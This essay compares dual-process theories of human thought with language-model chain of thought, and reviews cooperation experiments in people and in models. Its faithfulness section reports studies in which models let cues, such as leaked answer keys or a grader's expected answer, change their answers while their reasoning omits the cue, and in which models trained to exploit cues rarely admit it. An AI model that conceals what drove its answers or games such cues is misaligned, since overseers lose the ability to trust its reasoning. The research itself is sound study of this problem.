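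A readable chain of thought is not evidence that the model is aware of anything. Awareness is still the most tempting feature to infer from the written form, because the text seems to correspond to the conscious part of human thinking. Even the more modest claim that the chain is faithful, meaning that it states what determined the answer, needs its own evidence.

### What the extra tokens add

The same weights produce every token in both the reasoning and the answer, so k reasoning tokens add roughly k more passes through the same network. These extra passes can help with problems that need a sequence of dependent steps, because a single pass allows only a limited number of them.

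A network with 50 layers that answers with one token can run at most 50 layers in sequence. If it writes 200 reasoning tokens first, the longest possible sequence grows to about 50 × 201, or 10,050 layers. Models store intermediate results from earlier passes, but these results can only feed into layers at the same height or above. Only the written token carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom, where the next pass can start from it.

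Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, show how much it can help a model to have intermediate results in the text. They asked 11 openly available models to add five four-digit numbers. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 7.2% when the prompt contained only the addition problem, and from 28.5% to 96.1% when it also contained the partial sums. Because the researchers supplied the partial sums, the models had only the last addition left to do, so the test does not measure how well a model can produce the intermediate results itself.

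Serial computation explains the gains from chain of thought without a second mechanism. But it doesn't rule out two kinds of process, because one network could contain two different routines, and a chain of thought might switch it from one to the other. Human brains don't need two sorts of neuron for two sorts of thinking. To show that there are two kinds of process, researchers would have to find a change that disrupts one and leaves the other intact. The model uses the same weights with or without a chain of thought, but this is a strong argument only against the idea that a separate part of the model takes over when it starts to reason.

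### Whether written text works like working memory

The best defense of the mapping is that text does for a model what working memory does for a person. If so, a chain of thought would meet Evans and Stanovich's definition of a Type 2 process, and calling it System 2 would mean more than calling it long. The title of the essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* suggests a similar view of people, in which slow thinking is fast thinking with a place to store its results.

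The addition test fits this reply. The accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from about 5% to 96% once the partial sums were in the text. A person adding five long numbers in their head also has to store the partial sums and use them again.

Evans and Stanovich expect Type 2 thinking to be slow and sequential because human working memory is so limited. The text a language model works from can hold thousands of tokens and doesn't fade, although models often fail to use everything in a long input. A chain of thought is also sequential, but because the model writes one token at a time.

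A direct answer also depends on stored text, because the question is in the same input that would hold the reasoning. If using that text is enough to make a process Type 2, direct answers are Type 2 as well. A defender could count only text the model wrote, but would then have to explain why the partial sums helped so much when somebody else had written them.

Chain of thought is more like pencil and paper. They let a person solve longer problems, but the person still needs working memory to decide what to write next. A language model does the corresponding work inside each forward pass, and the chain of thought doesn't show what limits that work.

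Researchers could test the comparison by adapting the memory-load experiments. They might have a model repeat a string of digits between reasoning steps, and lengthen the string from trial to trial. If the text a model writes works like human working memory, even short strings should reduce how many problems it solves by reasoning, without affecting its quick answers. A drop in accuracy could have other causes, because irrelevant text can mislead a model for reasons unrelated to memory. But if the digits made no difference until the text became very long, the model's text would lack the limited capacity that gives the comparison its predictive value.

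### Evidence for and against a second mechanism

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski's own study contains evidence against simply mapping sampling to System 1 and chain of thought to System 2. The later chat models they tested remained accurate when prevented from writing out steps. On these puzzles, the models didn't need a chain of thought to avoid the tempting wrong answer, much as many people in De Neys's experiments gave the right answer before they had time to deliberate.

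A defender of the System 1 label can say that training made the correct answers automatic, as practice does in people. This may well be true, but the defender can then no longer use the label to predict that a direct answer will be the biased one, which was a large part of the label's appeal.

In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of a second mechanism more directly, by building one. In their systems, a base network predicts text while a second network reads the base's stored results and sends back a short series of latent tokens, which are lists of numbers that take the place of written reasoning. They compared these systems with a single network that had the same number of latent tokens and about half as many weights, and with Coconut, an earlier design in which one network repeatedly feeds its own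 last internal state back in as input.

The comparison used two small language models, GPT-2 and Qwen-3, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a logic test (ProsQA). The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Design | GPT-2, mathematics | GPT-2, logic | Qwen-3, mathematics | Qwen-3, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network with latent tokens | 26.5 | 97.7 | 38.5 | 99.5 |
| Two modules, trained together | 31.5 | 99.0 | 38.6 | 99.5 |
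| Two modules, base left unchanged | 12.0 | 54.1 | 24.0 | 79.0 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 | not tested | not tested |

The better two-module system beat the single network by five points on mathematics with GPT-2, and by very little or nothing elsewhere. Coconut, which has only one network, did best on mathematics with GPT-2. It makes a new pass for every latent token, about 13 in this test, compared with three for the two-module systems. This fits the idea that the number of sequential steps matters more than having a second module, although the designs also differ in other ways.

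One result favours two modules. On five tests of general knowledge and common sense, the two-module version of Qwen-3 averaged 49.4%, against 40.7% for the single network. But these tests don't especially require multi-step reasoning, and the two-module system had about twice as many weights. Further training had also damaged the ordinary Qwen-3 model, so part of the gap may reflect how well each design withstood that training.

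The researchers then found that the latent tokens mostly carried overlapping information rather than taking on different roles. Adding a training penalty made the tokens more distinct and raised accuracy from 51.1% to 62.6% on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 65 from 19, 36, 55 and 7. But the penalty also made the system worse at predicting ordinary text and didn't consistently help with the school mathematics problems. Coda-Forno and colleagues, whose models were tiny by current standards, conclude that current two-module systems mostly add computation, and they leave open whether a better design could do more.

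In *AI Mental Models*, Anthony (2026) built separate "intuition" and "deliberation" pathways into a very small network and trained it to predict how people respond to 64 syllogisms. The deliberation pathway's predictions correlated with people's responses at 0.82, and the intuition pathway's at 0.73. But the deliberation pathway was nearly three times as large as the intuition pathway, and its advantage over an ordinary network, whose correlation was 0.71, was not statistically reliable. Neither pathway writes out steps or makes extra passes. In this network, "deliberation" means using a different set of weights, whereas in a reasoning model it means using the same weights more often.

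Hanna and Corrado explain how a single network could learn to reason without a built-in second mechanism. They define thinking as taking actions that earn no reward and change nothing in the outside world, but lead to better actions later. In their model, each step of delay reduces the value of a reward, say by a tenth. Suppose acting now is worth 0.50 and acting after one thought would be worth 0.60. Thinking first is then worth 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54, so learning favours thinking first. If the thought raised the value only to 0.55, thinking first would be worth 0.495, and learning would favour acting immediately.

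Learning can therefore select a thought only if the thought brings out a better way of acting that the network already contains. Hanna and Corrado also prove that a perfect agent in this model would never think, because thinking would only delay the best action.

A small network that moves around a grid illustrates the idea. The researchers first trained it on examples in which the letter A came before a trip to one corner and the letter B came before a trip to the opposite corner. They then rewarded it only for visiting both corners in order. It learned to output A, go to the first corner, output B and go to the second. The letters had no effect on the grid, but they changed what the network did next, and it learned the task much faster than an otherwise identical network that couldn't output them. One network and one learning rule were enough to produce behaviour that functions as planning.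 It is less certain that the same explanation holds for large reasoning models, because the addition test shows only that they meet one of its conditions.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested the parallel with tasks on which deliberation makes people do worse. Chain of thought also made models do worse on some of these tasks, but not on others.

Written reasoning harmed the models on some, but not all, of these tasks where deliberation harms people. This suggests that some of the causes are shared and others are not. For example, a person may lose track of details while thinking, but a model still has the whole question in its input. Findings about people are therefore useful for choosing what to test in a model, but the model still has to be tested.

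### Short and long chains as one process

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, use language models as a template for human thought, reversing the usual comparison. They propose that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. In their account, a single network produces both fast thinking, which is a short chain of completions, and slow thinking, which is a long one. Given the bat-and-ball problem, the network may answer "10 cents" immediately, or it may first set up the two equations and then answer "5 cents".

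The theory explains the effect of memory load without a second system. Someone rehearsing digits has to keep bringing them back to mind, which interrupts a long chain of thought, but a short chain leaves little time for interruption. The theory also explains why people hesitate over an answer they go on to give. When two completions are both likely, the person feels the uncertainty as conflict.

A standard measure of such uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible completion. If "10 cents" has a probability of 0.9 and "5 cents" has 0.1, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If each has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. Leibo and colleagues view deliberation as a habit that people have learned for dealing with high entropy.

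This account does not imply that a longer chain is more accurate. Leibo and colleagues apply it to an experiment by Dan Kahan and others, in which people read a table about gun control and crime. Such a table might show that crime fell in 200 cities with a gun ban and rose in 100, while it fell in 90 cities without a ban and rose in 30. Crime fell in more cities with a ban, but the odds of a fall were better without one, at 3 to 1 compared with 2 to 1. People who are good with numbers can still misread such a table when the correct reading conflicts with their politics. According to the theory, political identity steers the chain, and each further step adds another reason to dismiss the calculation.

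The researchers wrote the paper's chains of thought as illustrations, so the chains show what the theory could explain but are not evidence for it. Because the theory models people on language models, its success in explaining human findings couldn't be independent evidence that the two work alike.

Leibo and colleagues' account is also less unified than it first appears. It replaces two mechanisms with one, but it still separates explicit norms, which people have to retrieve from memory and keep in mind, from implicit norms, which practice has built into the network. Only the implicit norms work reliably when people are distracted. Evans and Stanovich could describe this as the difference between Type 2 and Type 1, since explicit norms need working memory and implicit norms do not.

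Their explanation of deliberation suggests a test on language models, where researchers can sometimes read the probabilities directly. They could record how evenly a model's direct answers split on each of many questions, then check whether it writes longer chains of thought on the questions with the most even split.

### Which uses of the labels are safe

"System 1" and "System 2" do little harm as names for two experimental conditions, provided that researchers state how they prompted the model and how many tokens it used. The labels can also inspire useful engineering. Ziabari and colleagues combined their intuitive and analytical models by choosing, for each question, the answer with lower and steadier entropy, and the combination did better on nearly all their tests. The method relies on entropy, which can be measured from the output, so it would work just as well if the models had other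 names.

These labels become a problem when they lead readers to accept predictions that nobody has tested. The claim that a model needs rest is an unusually clear example, but others are easier to miss. Someone who reads that a model answered "in System 2 mode" may expect its answer to be less biased, or a limit on reasoning tokens to affect it as a deadline affects a person. The first expectation fails on some of the tasks that Liu and colleagues studied. The second can fail because a token limit may cut the response off before it contains any answer.

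The default-interventionist picture also assumes that the chain of thought corrects a first answer. Researchers who compare direct with reasoned answers usually get them from separate requests. A model that answers "10 cents" to one request may never have favoured that answer in the request where it reasoned to "5 cents". To show that reasoning overrode a default, researchers would need to measure which answer the model favoured before the chain began and follow the same response to its end.

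The same caution applies to the hope that reasoning makes choices more consistent. Separately sampled chains of thought can converge on the correct answer to a sum, but a choice between a sure $50 and a gamble may not have a correct answer.

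## Whether written reasoning produces the answer it accompanies

Deliberation matters in a two-system theory because it can determine the answer. When System 2 replaces "10 cents" with "5 cents", the person says "5 cents" because they deliberated. A chain of thought plays the same role only if the model's answer depends on its contents. The chain might instead justify an answer that something else in the prompt had already determined. One of the earliest dual-process papers raised the same possibility about people.

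### Reasons that fit any choice

Evans and Stanovich count *Dual Processes in Reasoning?*, a 1975 paper by Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans on the Wason selection task, among the origins of dual-process theories of reasoning. In the standard version of the task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and participants choose which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, only 5 of the first 128 students Wason tested got this right, while 46% chose A and 4.

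Wason and Evans suspected that people were choosing the cards the rule mentions, a tendency they called matching bias. Adding a "not" to the rule helps test this. Suppose the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side does not have an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an even number would break this rule, so A and 4 are now the correct cards, and people who match will get it right without understanding why.

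Wason and Evans gave people both kinds of rule and asked for written reasons. People who chose correctly under the negative rule tended to explain that they were looking for a card that could break it, which is the right reason. Under the positive rule, they tended to choose the matching cards again and say they were looking for cards that would confirm it. Someone who had understood one problem should have solved the other. According to *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, Wason and Evans concluded that automatic processes outside awareness drove the choices, and that verbal reasoning then supplied an explanation to fit each one.

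Evans and Wason then gave separate groups different solutions to a reasoning problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked for a justification. People tended to justify whichever solution they received, and were generally very confident in their reasons. This shows that people can produce convincing reasons for an answer they didn't reach, but not that the reasons they give for their own answers are always made up afterwards. In *Rationality and the illusion of choice*, Evans (2014) still holds that people often don't know why they made a decision and make up theories about it. But he also thinks they can imagine possible futures and sometimes override a habit as a result, so he doesn't treat all deliberation as rationalisation.

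### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can look for rationalisation in language models by asking a question twice, once unchanged and once with a cue that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the cue in its chain of thought, the chain has left out something that helped determine the answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), their cues included answers attributed to an authority and worked examples whose correct options followed a positional pattern. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them. These were early models whose developers had not trained them to reason at length.

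*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that included it. Chen and colleagues also found that a model taught by reinforcement learning to exploit such cues mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

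Young's own study put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, the newest released in early 2026. Five kinds of written cue moved 10,276 answers to the option the cue favoured. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main classifier to determine whether each chain of thought acknowledged relying on the cue. A second classifier combined keyword matching with a panel of three other models.

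| Cue | Answers moved | Acknowledged, by the main classifier | Acknowledged, by the second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
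| Someone obtained this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The rates are much higher than in the earlier studies, but they depend heavily on the method of measurement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues' test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The two classifiers' results differ most for the cue that gives a professor's opinion. The first classifier has to determine whether the answer depends on that opinion. The second counts any chain that matches a phrase such as "the professor believes", even if the chain then presents the answer as the result of independent reasoning.

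The cue about an earlier conversation bears most directly on consistency. A model that switches to its supposed earlier answer will look consistent, but only because the prompt supplied that answer. According to the main classifier, the chain of thought acknowledged the cue's influence in about a third of cases.

That figure may be too low, because Young ran each question only once without a cue and once with each cue. Some answers could have moved for unrelated reasons, and there is no reason for a chain to mention a cue that had no effect. A sixth cue, which only changed the order of the options, moved 186 of 5,976 answers to the target. If as many answers moved by chance with the earlier-conversation cue, and none of those chains counted as acknowledging it, the rate among the remaining cases would be about 50%, so about half of those chains would still have left out a cue that changed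 the answer.

Longer reasoning did not reliably lead to more disclosure. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest chains, with a median of 3,818 tokens, but acknowledged cues 56.9% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged them 84.9% of the time with a median of 951 tokens. The number of parameters used per token also explained little. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which covers 16 frontier models including GPT-5.4, agrees with Young that training matters more than size.

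The final answer is an even less complete record than the chain. In a rougher keyword count, the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a final answer may omit the cue because it is short. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually miss the cue's influence.

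*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might make a model more likely to begin with one line of argument, which then leads it to the answer. The chain would be an incomplete explanation of the answer, but the answer would still depend on the chain's reasoning.

### Changing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

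The question stays in the model's input while the model writes its chain of thought, so the question can affect the answer directly as well as through the chain. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes three properties that a faithful chain should have. The chain is complete if it includes everything in the prompt that affects the answer, which is what the cue tests check. It is sufficient if knowing the chain makes the answer easier to predict, and necessary if changing the chain changes the answer. A chain can predict the answer perfectly without being necessary, because the model may be answering directly from the question.

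Researchers test whether a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer by interfering with that reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several methods, including asking for the answer before any reasoning, inserting a mistake, and replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning, by contrast, should not change the answer, because the meaning stays the same.

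Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted mistakes into the reasoning of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. After a model had answered a question correctly in several steps, they changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. In the bat-and-ball problem, they might change "2b = 0.10" to "2b = 0.30". A model that uses the altered line will answer "15 cents". One that answers "5 cents" has either corrected the line in writing or ignored it.

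Changing a number led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems and 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic. The size of the planted error made little difference. A written assertion of a wrong result also had more effect on the harder arithmetic (18.6%) than on the school problems (6.5%), though on the arithmetic it had less effect than a changed number. With Llama-3.1-8B, changed numbers led to wrong answers in about 12% of cases on the school problems and about 78% on the arithmetic.

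The pattern also appeared among questions with the same format. On multiple-choice questions from 29 subjects, planted errors led Gemma to a wrong answer in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. Jia and Mu conclude that the written steps matter more as a task approaches the limit of the model's ability. This fits the argument that a chain lets a model complete sequences of steps too long for a single pass. On the hard arithmetic, the model often can't recover the correct intermediate result from the question alone, so it uses the one in the text.

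This is good evidence that some chains help compute the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other studies that found reasoning more faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites work in which models kept writing long after their answer was fixed, so a chain that starts by computing the answer may end by justifying it.

The low figures for easy problems are harder to interpret. If a model can get the answer from either the question or the chain, a mistake planted in the chain won't change the answer, even if the model would otherwise have used the chain. The model also writes new steps after the mistake, and those may lead to the correct answer. A model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" has responded to the altered step, even though its final answer stays the same. Jia and Mu's figures therefore measure how often an error carries through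 to the answer, which is less than the full influence of the chain.

The same caution applies to their one reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Planted errors led it to a wrong answer in only 2.7% to 16.8% of cases, depending on the set of questions. Jia and Mu attribute this to self-checking that the model learned in training. But they altered the steps after the model's thinking section, so the low figures are weak evidence about whether the thinking determines the answer.

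Planting a mistake also can't show where the original steps came from. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to favour option C, the model writes an argument for C, and the final answer follows from the argument. Changing the argument would change the answer, so the chain would pass the test for necessity. But the argument would still be a rationalisation, because the model wrote it to reach the answer the professor had suggested. Jia and Mu accept this limit and claim only that the chain can affect the answer. To show that a chain explains an answer, researchers also need evidence about what produced the chain.

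### Good reasons for conflicting choices

Suppose a model receives the disease problem in two separate conversations. When the prompt describes lives saved, the model chooses the certain option and writes that it would be wrong to gamble with 200 lives. When the prompt describes deaths, it chooses the gamble and writes that it can't accept 400 certain deaths. Neither argument mentions the wording, and each looks like a considered decision on its own. A reader would have to compare the two to see that the model reversed its choice even though the programmes were the same.

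Wason and Evans's participants did much the same, explaining one choice as an attempt to disprove the rule and the other as an attempt to confirm it. Because the model never receives both versions together, it could write in its chain of thought that the wording might sway its choice, but not that the choice had changed.

When a model makes conflicting choices on two wordings of the same question, the wording may have determined each choice directly, with the reasoning only justifying it afterward. Or the wording may have led the model to write different arguments, which then determined the choices. Researchers could test this by placing the argument written for one version after the question from the other. If the model makes the choice that the argument supports, the reasoning affects the choice. If it makes the choice it originally made for that question, the wording affects the choice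 directly. The two original choices would be inconsistent in either case, since even reasoning that fully determines each choice can lead to a different one for each wording.

Jia and Mu's results don't predict whether a model's preferences are likely to depend on its written reasoning. Jia and Mu measure difficulty by how often a model gets the correct answer, and many choices don't have one. Comparing a sure $50 with a coin flip for $120 takes almost no arithmetic, so the model might not need to write out its reasoning, but how it weighs the risk could still depend on what it writes.

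*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a test that doesn't require a correct answer. The researcher changes the factor in the question that the chain presents as decisive, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the chain implies. Suppose a model takes the $50, and its chain gives the reason that the coin flip could leave it with nothing. The researcher could offer a coin flip that pays either $120 or $45. If the model still takes the $50 nearly every time, the risk of getting nothing probably didn't decide the original choice.

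## Inferring intuition from speed: cooperation in people and in models

Researchers can at least alter a language model's written chain of thought. People leave no such record, so psychologists have often inferred how someone reached a choice from how long the choice took. One well-known inference of this kind is about cooperation, and researchers have since applied its conclusion to language models.

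David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak inferred intuition from speed in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), using a public goods game. In one version, four strangers get $4 each and privately decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so every dollar contributed returns 50 cents to each player, including the contributor. A player therefore earns more by keeping the money, whatever the others do. If all four contribute everything, each leaves with $8. If one keeps the $4 while the others contribute everything, that player leaves with $10 and the others with $6.

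Rand, Greene and Nowak found that people who decided faster contributed more, and concluded that people cooperate intuitively and become selfish when they take time to calculate. Rand and colleagues explain this with the social heuristics hypothesis. Cooperating often benefits people in everyday life, so many acquire it as a habit, and only reflection shows them that it costs them money in an anonymous, one-time game.

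### Who meets a deadline

A link between speed and giving could have many causes, so the three researchers also ran experiments that controlled when people could decide. One group had to decide within 10 seconds, and another had to wait at least 10 seconds. Each person answered only once, unlike in two-response experiments, so the researchers were comparing different people.

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the laboratory version with 3,596 people in 21 laboratories. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more of their money people contributed under time pressure than after a delay.

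| People in the analysis | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who kept to the time limits | 15.31 | 10.37 |
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.37 |

Rand, Greene and Nowak reported the comparison in the first row. The figure of 8.6 for everyone in their experiment has a 95% confidence interval from −1.84 to 19.00, so it is compatible with no effect. The replication's figure of −0.37 is much more precise, with an interval from −2.60 to 1.86.

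Excluding people who broke the time limits, and so didn't follow the experiment's instructions, can bias the comparison because the two limits remove different kinds of people. In the replication, 65.9% of those under time pressure missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of those told to wait failed to do so. Exclusion therefore removes most slow deciders from the time-pressure group but leaves them in the other.

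Suppose a third of people are quick deciders who contribute 70% of their money, the rest are slow deciders who contribute 55%, and a deadline changes nobody's contribution. If people are randomly assigned to either meet a deadline or wait before deciding, both groups average 60%. But if only the quick deciders meet the deadline, while everyone told to wait does so, excluding those who missed the deadline produces averages of 70% and 60%, a gap of 10 points even though time pressure had no effect. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, and excluding people for how they behaved after assignment undoes that similarity.

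In *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, Rand (2017) replies that including everyone also has a drawback. If two-thirds of the people under pressure didn't hurry, their answers dilute any effect on those who did. He calculates that the replication is compatible with a true effect of up to 5.45 points, the top of the confidence interval divided by the share who met the deadline (1.86/0.341).

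This is a fair objection to treating the result as proof of no effect. But 5.45 points is only about half of the 10.37 found among people who kept to the time limits. Either excluding those who didn't inflated the gap, or the deadline made people who missed it less generous. Rand suggests the deadline may have made them less generous, because the replication added an on-screen timer, and watching it reach zero could have annoyed or confused people. He acknowledges that he thought of this after seeing the results.

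Rand also adjusted for traits such as trust and experience with similar studies, and the gap among those who kept to the limits didn't shrink. Those traits are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but people can differ in other ways that affect both their speed and their generosity.

A better solution is to get more people to meet the deadline. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, let 935 people practise with the on-screen slider beforehand and told them they would earn nothing from the task if they broke the time limit. Most people in both groups complied, and those under time pressure contributed more. According to Isler and colleagues, theirs was the first time-pressure study by researchers outside Rand's group to find evidence of the effect. But Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, found that extreme time pressure made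 people less cooperative in a related game. Time pressure may increase cooperation under some conditions, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that hurried people give more.

### Quick choices and easy choices

Even without a deadline, the original link between speed and giving has another explanation. People decide quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem about equally good. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two imaginary experimenters who want to know whether people intuitively favour ale or bourbon. One offers excellent ales and poor bourbons, so most people choose ale, and do so quickly. The other offers the reverse and finds that bourbon choices are faster. They reach opposite conclusions only because they offered different drinks.

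The same can happen with giving. Suppose Ana values a dollar that another player receives at 25 cents, and the experimenter varies how much each of the four players receives for every dollar contributed. If each receives 90 cents, contributing a dollar is worth 90 cents to Ana plus a quarter of the $2.70 that goes to the others, or about $1.58, and she clearly prefers to contribute. If each receives 30 cents, contributing a dollar is worth 30 cents plus a quarter of 90 cents, or about 53 cents, and she clearly prefers to keep it. If each receives 50 cents, contributing is worth about 88 cents, close enough to a dollar to make her hesitate.

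Suppose Ana takes 10 seconds when the options are equally good, and one second less for every 10 cents of difference between them. She takes about 4 seconds to give in the first game, 5 seconds to keep her money in the second and 9 seconds to keep it in the third. She makes the same calculation each time, but an observer might call her intuitively generous after seeing only the first game, or intuitively selfish after seeing only the second.

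Krajbich and colleagues had 175 people play all three games, and compared the faster half with the slower half in each.

| Return to each player per unit contributed | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |

People who decided faster gave more in the first game and less in the last. The difference in the middle game, which used the original experiment's return, was small enough to be due to chance. If intuition always favoured cooperation, and faster decisions were more intuitive, faster people should have given more in all three games.

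In a separate experiment, 25 people chose between ways of dividing money with someone else. Selfish choices were faster, at about 2.8 seconds against 3.1, but the difference disappeared once Krajbich and colleagues accounted for how strongly each person preferred one option. The selfish option was clearly attractive in more of the choices, so the faster responses need not mean that selfishness is intuitive.

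Strength of preference may also help explain why excluding people who missed the time limits affected the replication so much. If people who decide quickly mostly have strong preferences, most of them will give where giving is popular. In three of the 21 laboratories, people in both groups contributed slightly less than half their money on average. Among those who kept to the time limits in these laboratories, the gaps between the groups were −2.5, −5.7 and 5.6 points, well below the overall 10.37. Three laboratories are too few to settle the question, and the social heuristics hypothesis also predicts a smaller effect among people who have not learned to expect cooperation.

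Dual-process theorists accept much of this criticism. Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Commentary*, call it a "labeling fallacy" to conclude that an answer was intuitive because it was fast or deliberate because it was slow. They object mainly to the suggestion that the whole theory depends on this inference. They defend comparing how long people take on problems with and without a conflict, as in the experiments with trays of marbles, but accept that a single-process theory can also explain the difference.

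Rand changed how he interpreted how quickly people decide when they set their own pace. Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, found that people took longer to choose middling contributions than extreme ones, and concluded that decision times are not a direct measure of intuition or reflection. (This is Anthony Evans, not the dual-process theorist Jonathan Evans.) Rand still thinks that intuition favours cooperation, but he now relies on experiments that try to change how people think, including time-pressure studies.

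### The same claim about language models

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title from the 2012 paper and tests whether that paper's conclusion holds for models. In its version of the public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and contributes either all of them or none. It also uses a two-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives 200. In both games, a player earns more by keeping the points, whatever the others do.

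They compared models from four developers with and without extended reasoning, running each game 100 times. The table shows how many times each model cooperated.

| Without extended reasoning → with it | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

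Cooperation fell in every row, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek-V3 kept its points in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas without extended reasoning, so it showed little spontaneous giving. V3 may also have written out some reasoning before choosing. The researchers let the models answer in plain text, and they recognise that even models such as GPT-4o sometimes reason in their answers. Counting the tokens before each choice would show whether V3 answered directly.

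The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because OpenAI trained the two models differently. Either the training or the written chain of reasoning could have changed the choices, a problem that also affects comparisons of risky choice. Li and Shirado assume that each pair of models shares much of its data and training because their release dates are close, but the models could still differ in what later training rewarded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides a better comparison, because the researchers could turn its extended thinking on and off. With it on, cooperation fell by only 4 and 6 percentage points in these two games. But the effect wasn't always negligible. When the model could divide 100 points with a partner as it liked, it gave away an average of 41 points without extended thinking and 32 with it.

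Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o alone. Its cooperation rate fell from 0.96 to 0.33 when they asked it to write 15 reasoning steps before choosing. Both conditions used the same model, so a difference in training can't explain the drop, but the steps did more than add computation. In one trial with five steps, GPT-4o's steps were to clarify the objective, examine the results of cooperating, examine the results of keeping the points, compare them, and consider uncertainty to "ensure self-interest".

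The game's instructions described the pay-offs and stated that the best strategy was uncertain, but they did not set a goal of earning as many points as possible. Once the model had written that it should ensure its own interest, that phrase could influence its choice. Arithmetic shows that contributing 100 points brings back only 50, but it can't determine whether the player should care about its own points or the group's.

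Li and Shirado could correctly reply that GPT-4o generated the steps itself, so a shift towards self-interest is part of what happens when it reasons. The experiment does show that asking GPT-4o for steps makes it cooperate less, but it doesn't show that more reasoning makes it selfish whatever the reasoning contains. To test that, researchers could keep the number of steps fixed and vary whether the last one concerns the player's points, the group's total or neither. If cooperation fell equally in all three cases, the wording of that step would not be the cause.

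Another of their tests has a similar weakness. They showed GPT-4o its first answer and told it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again, which reduced cooperation by 57.7%. A model might treat that request as a sign that its first answer was wrong. Since nearly all the first answers were to contribute, almost any change would reduce cooperation. Repeating the test on DeepSeek-V3, which usually kept its points at first, would show whether reflection makes models more selfish or just makes them switch answers.

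### What the comparison with people adds

The models' results matter whether or not they resemble people's. When Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds, groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of only o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed, and GPT-4o became less cooperative over time. Anyone who wants AI agents to share a resource has reason to test for these effects. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

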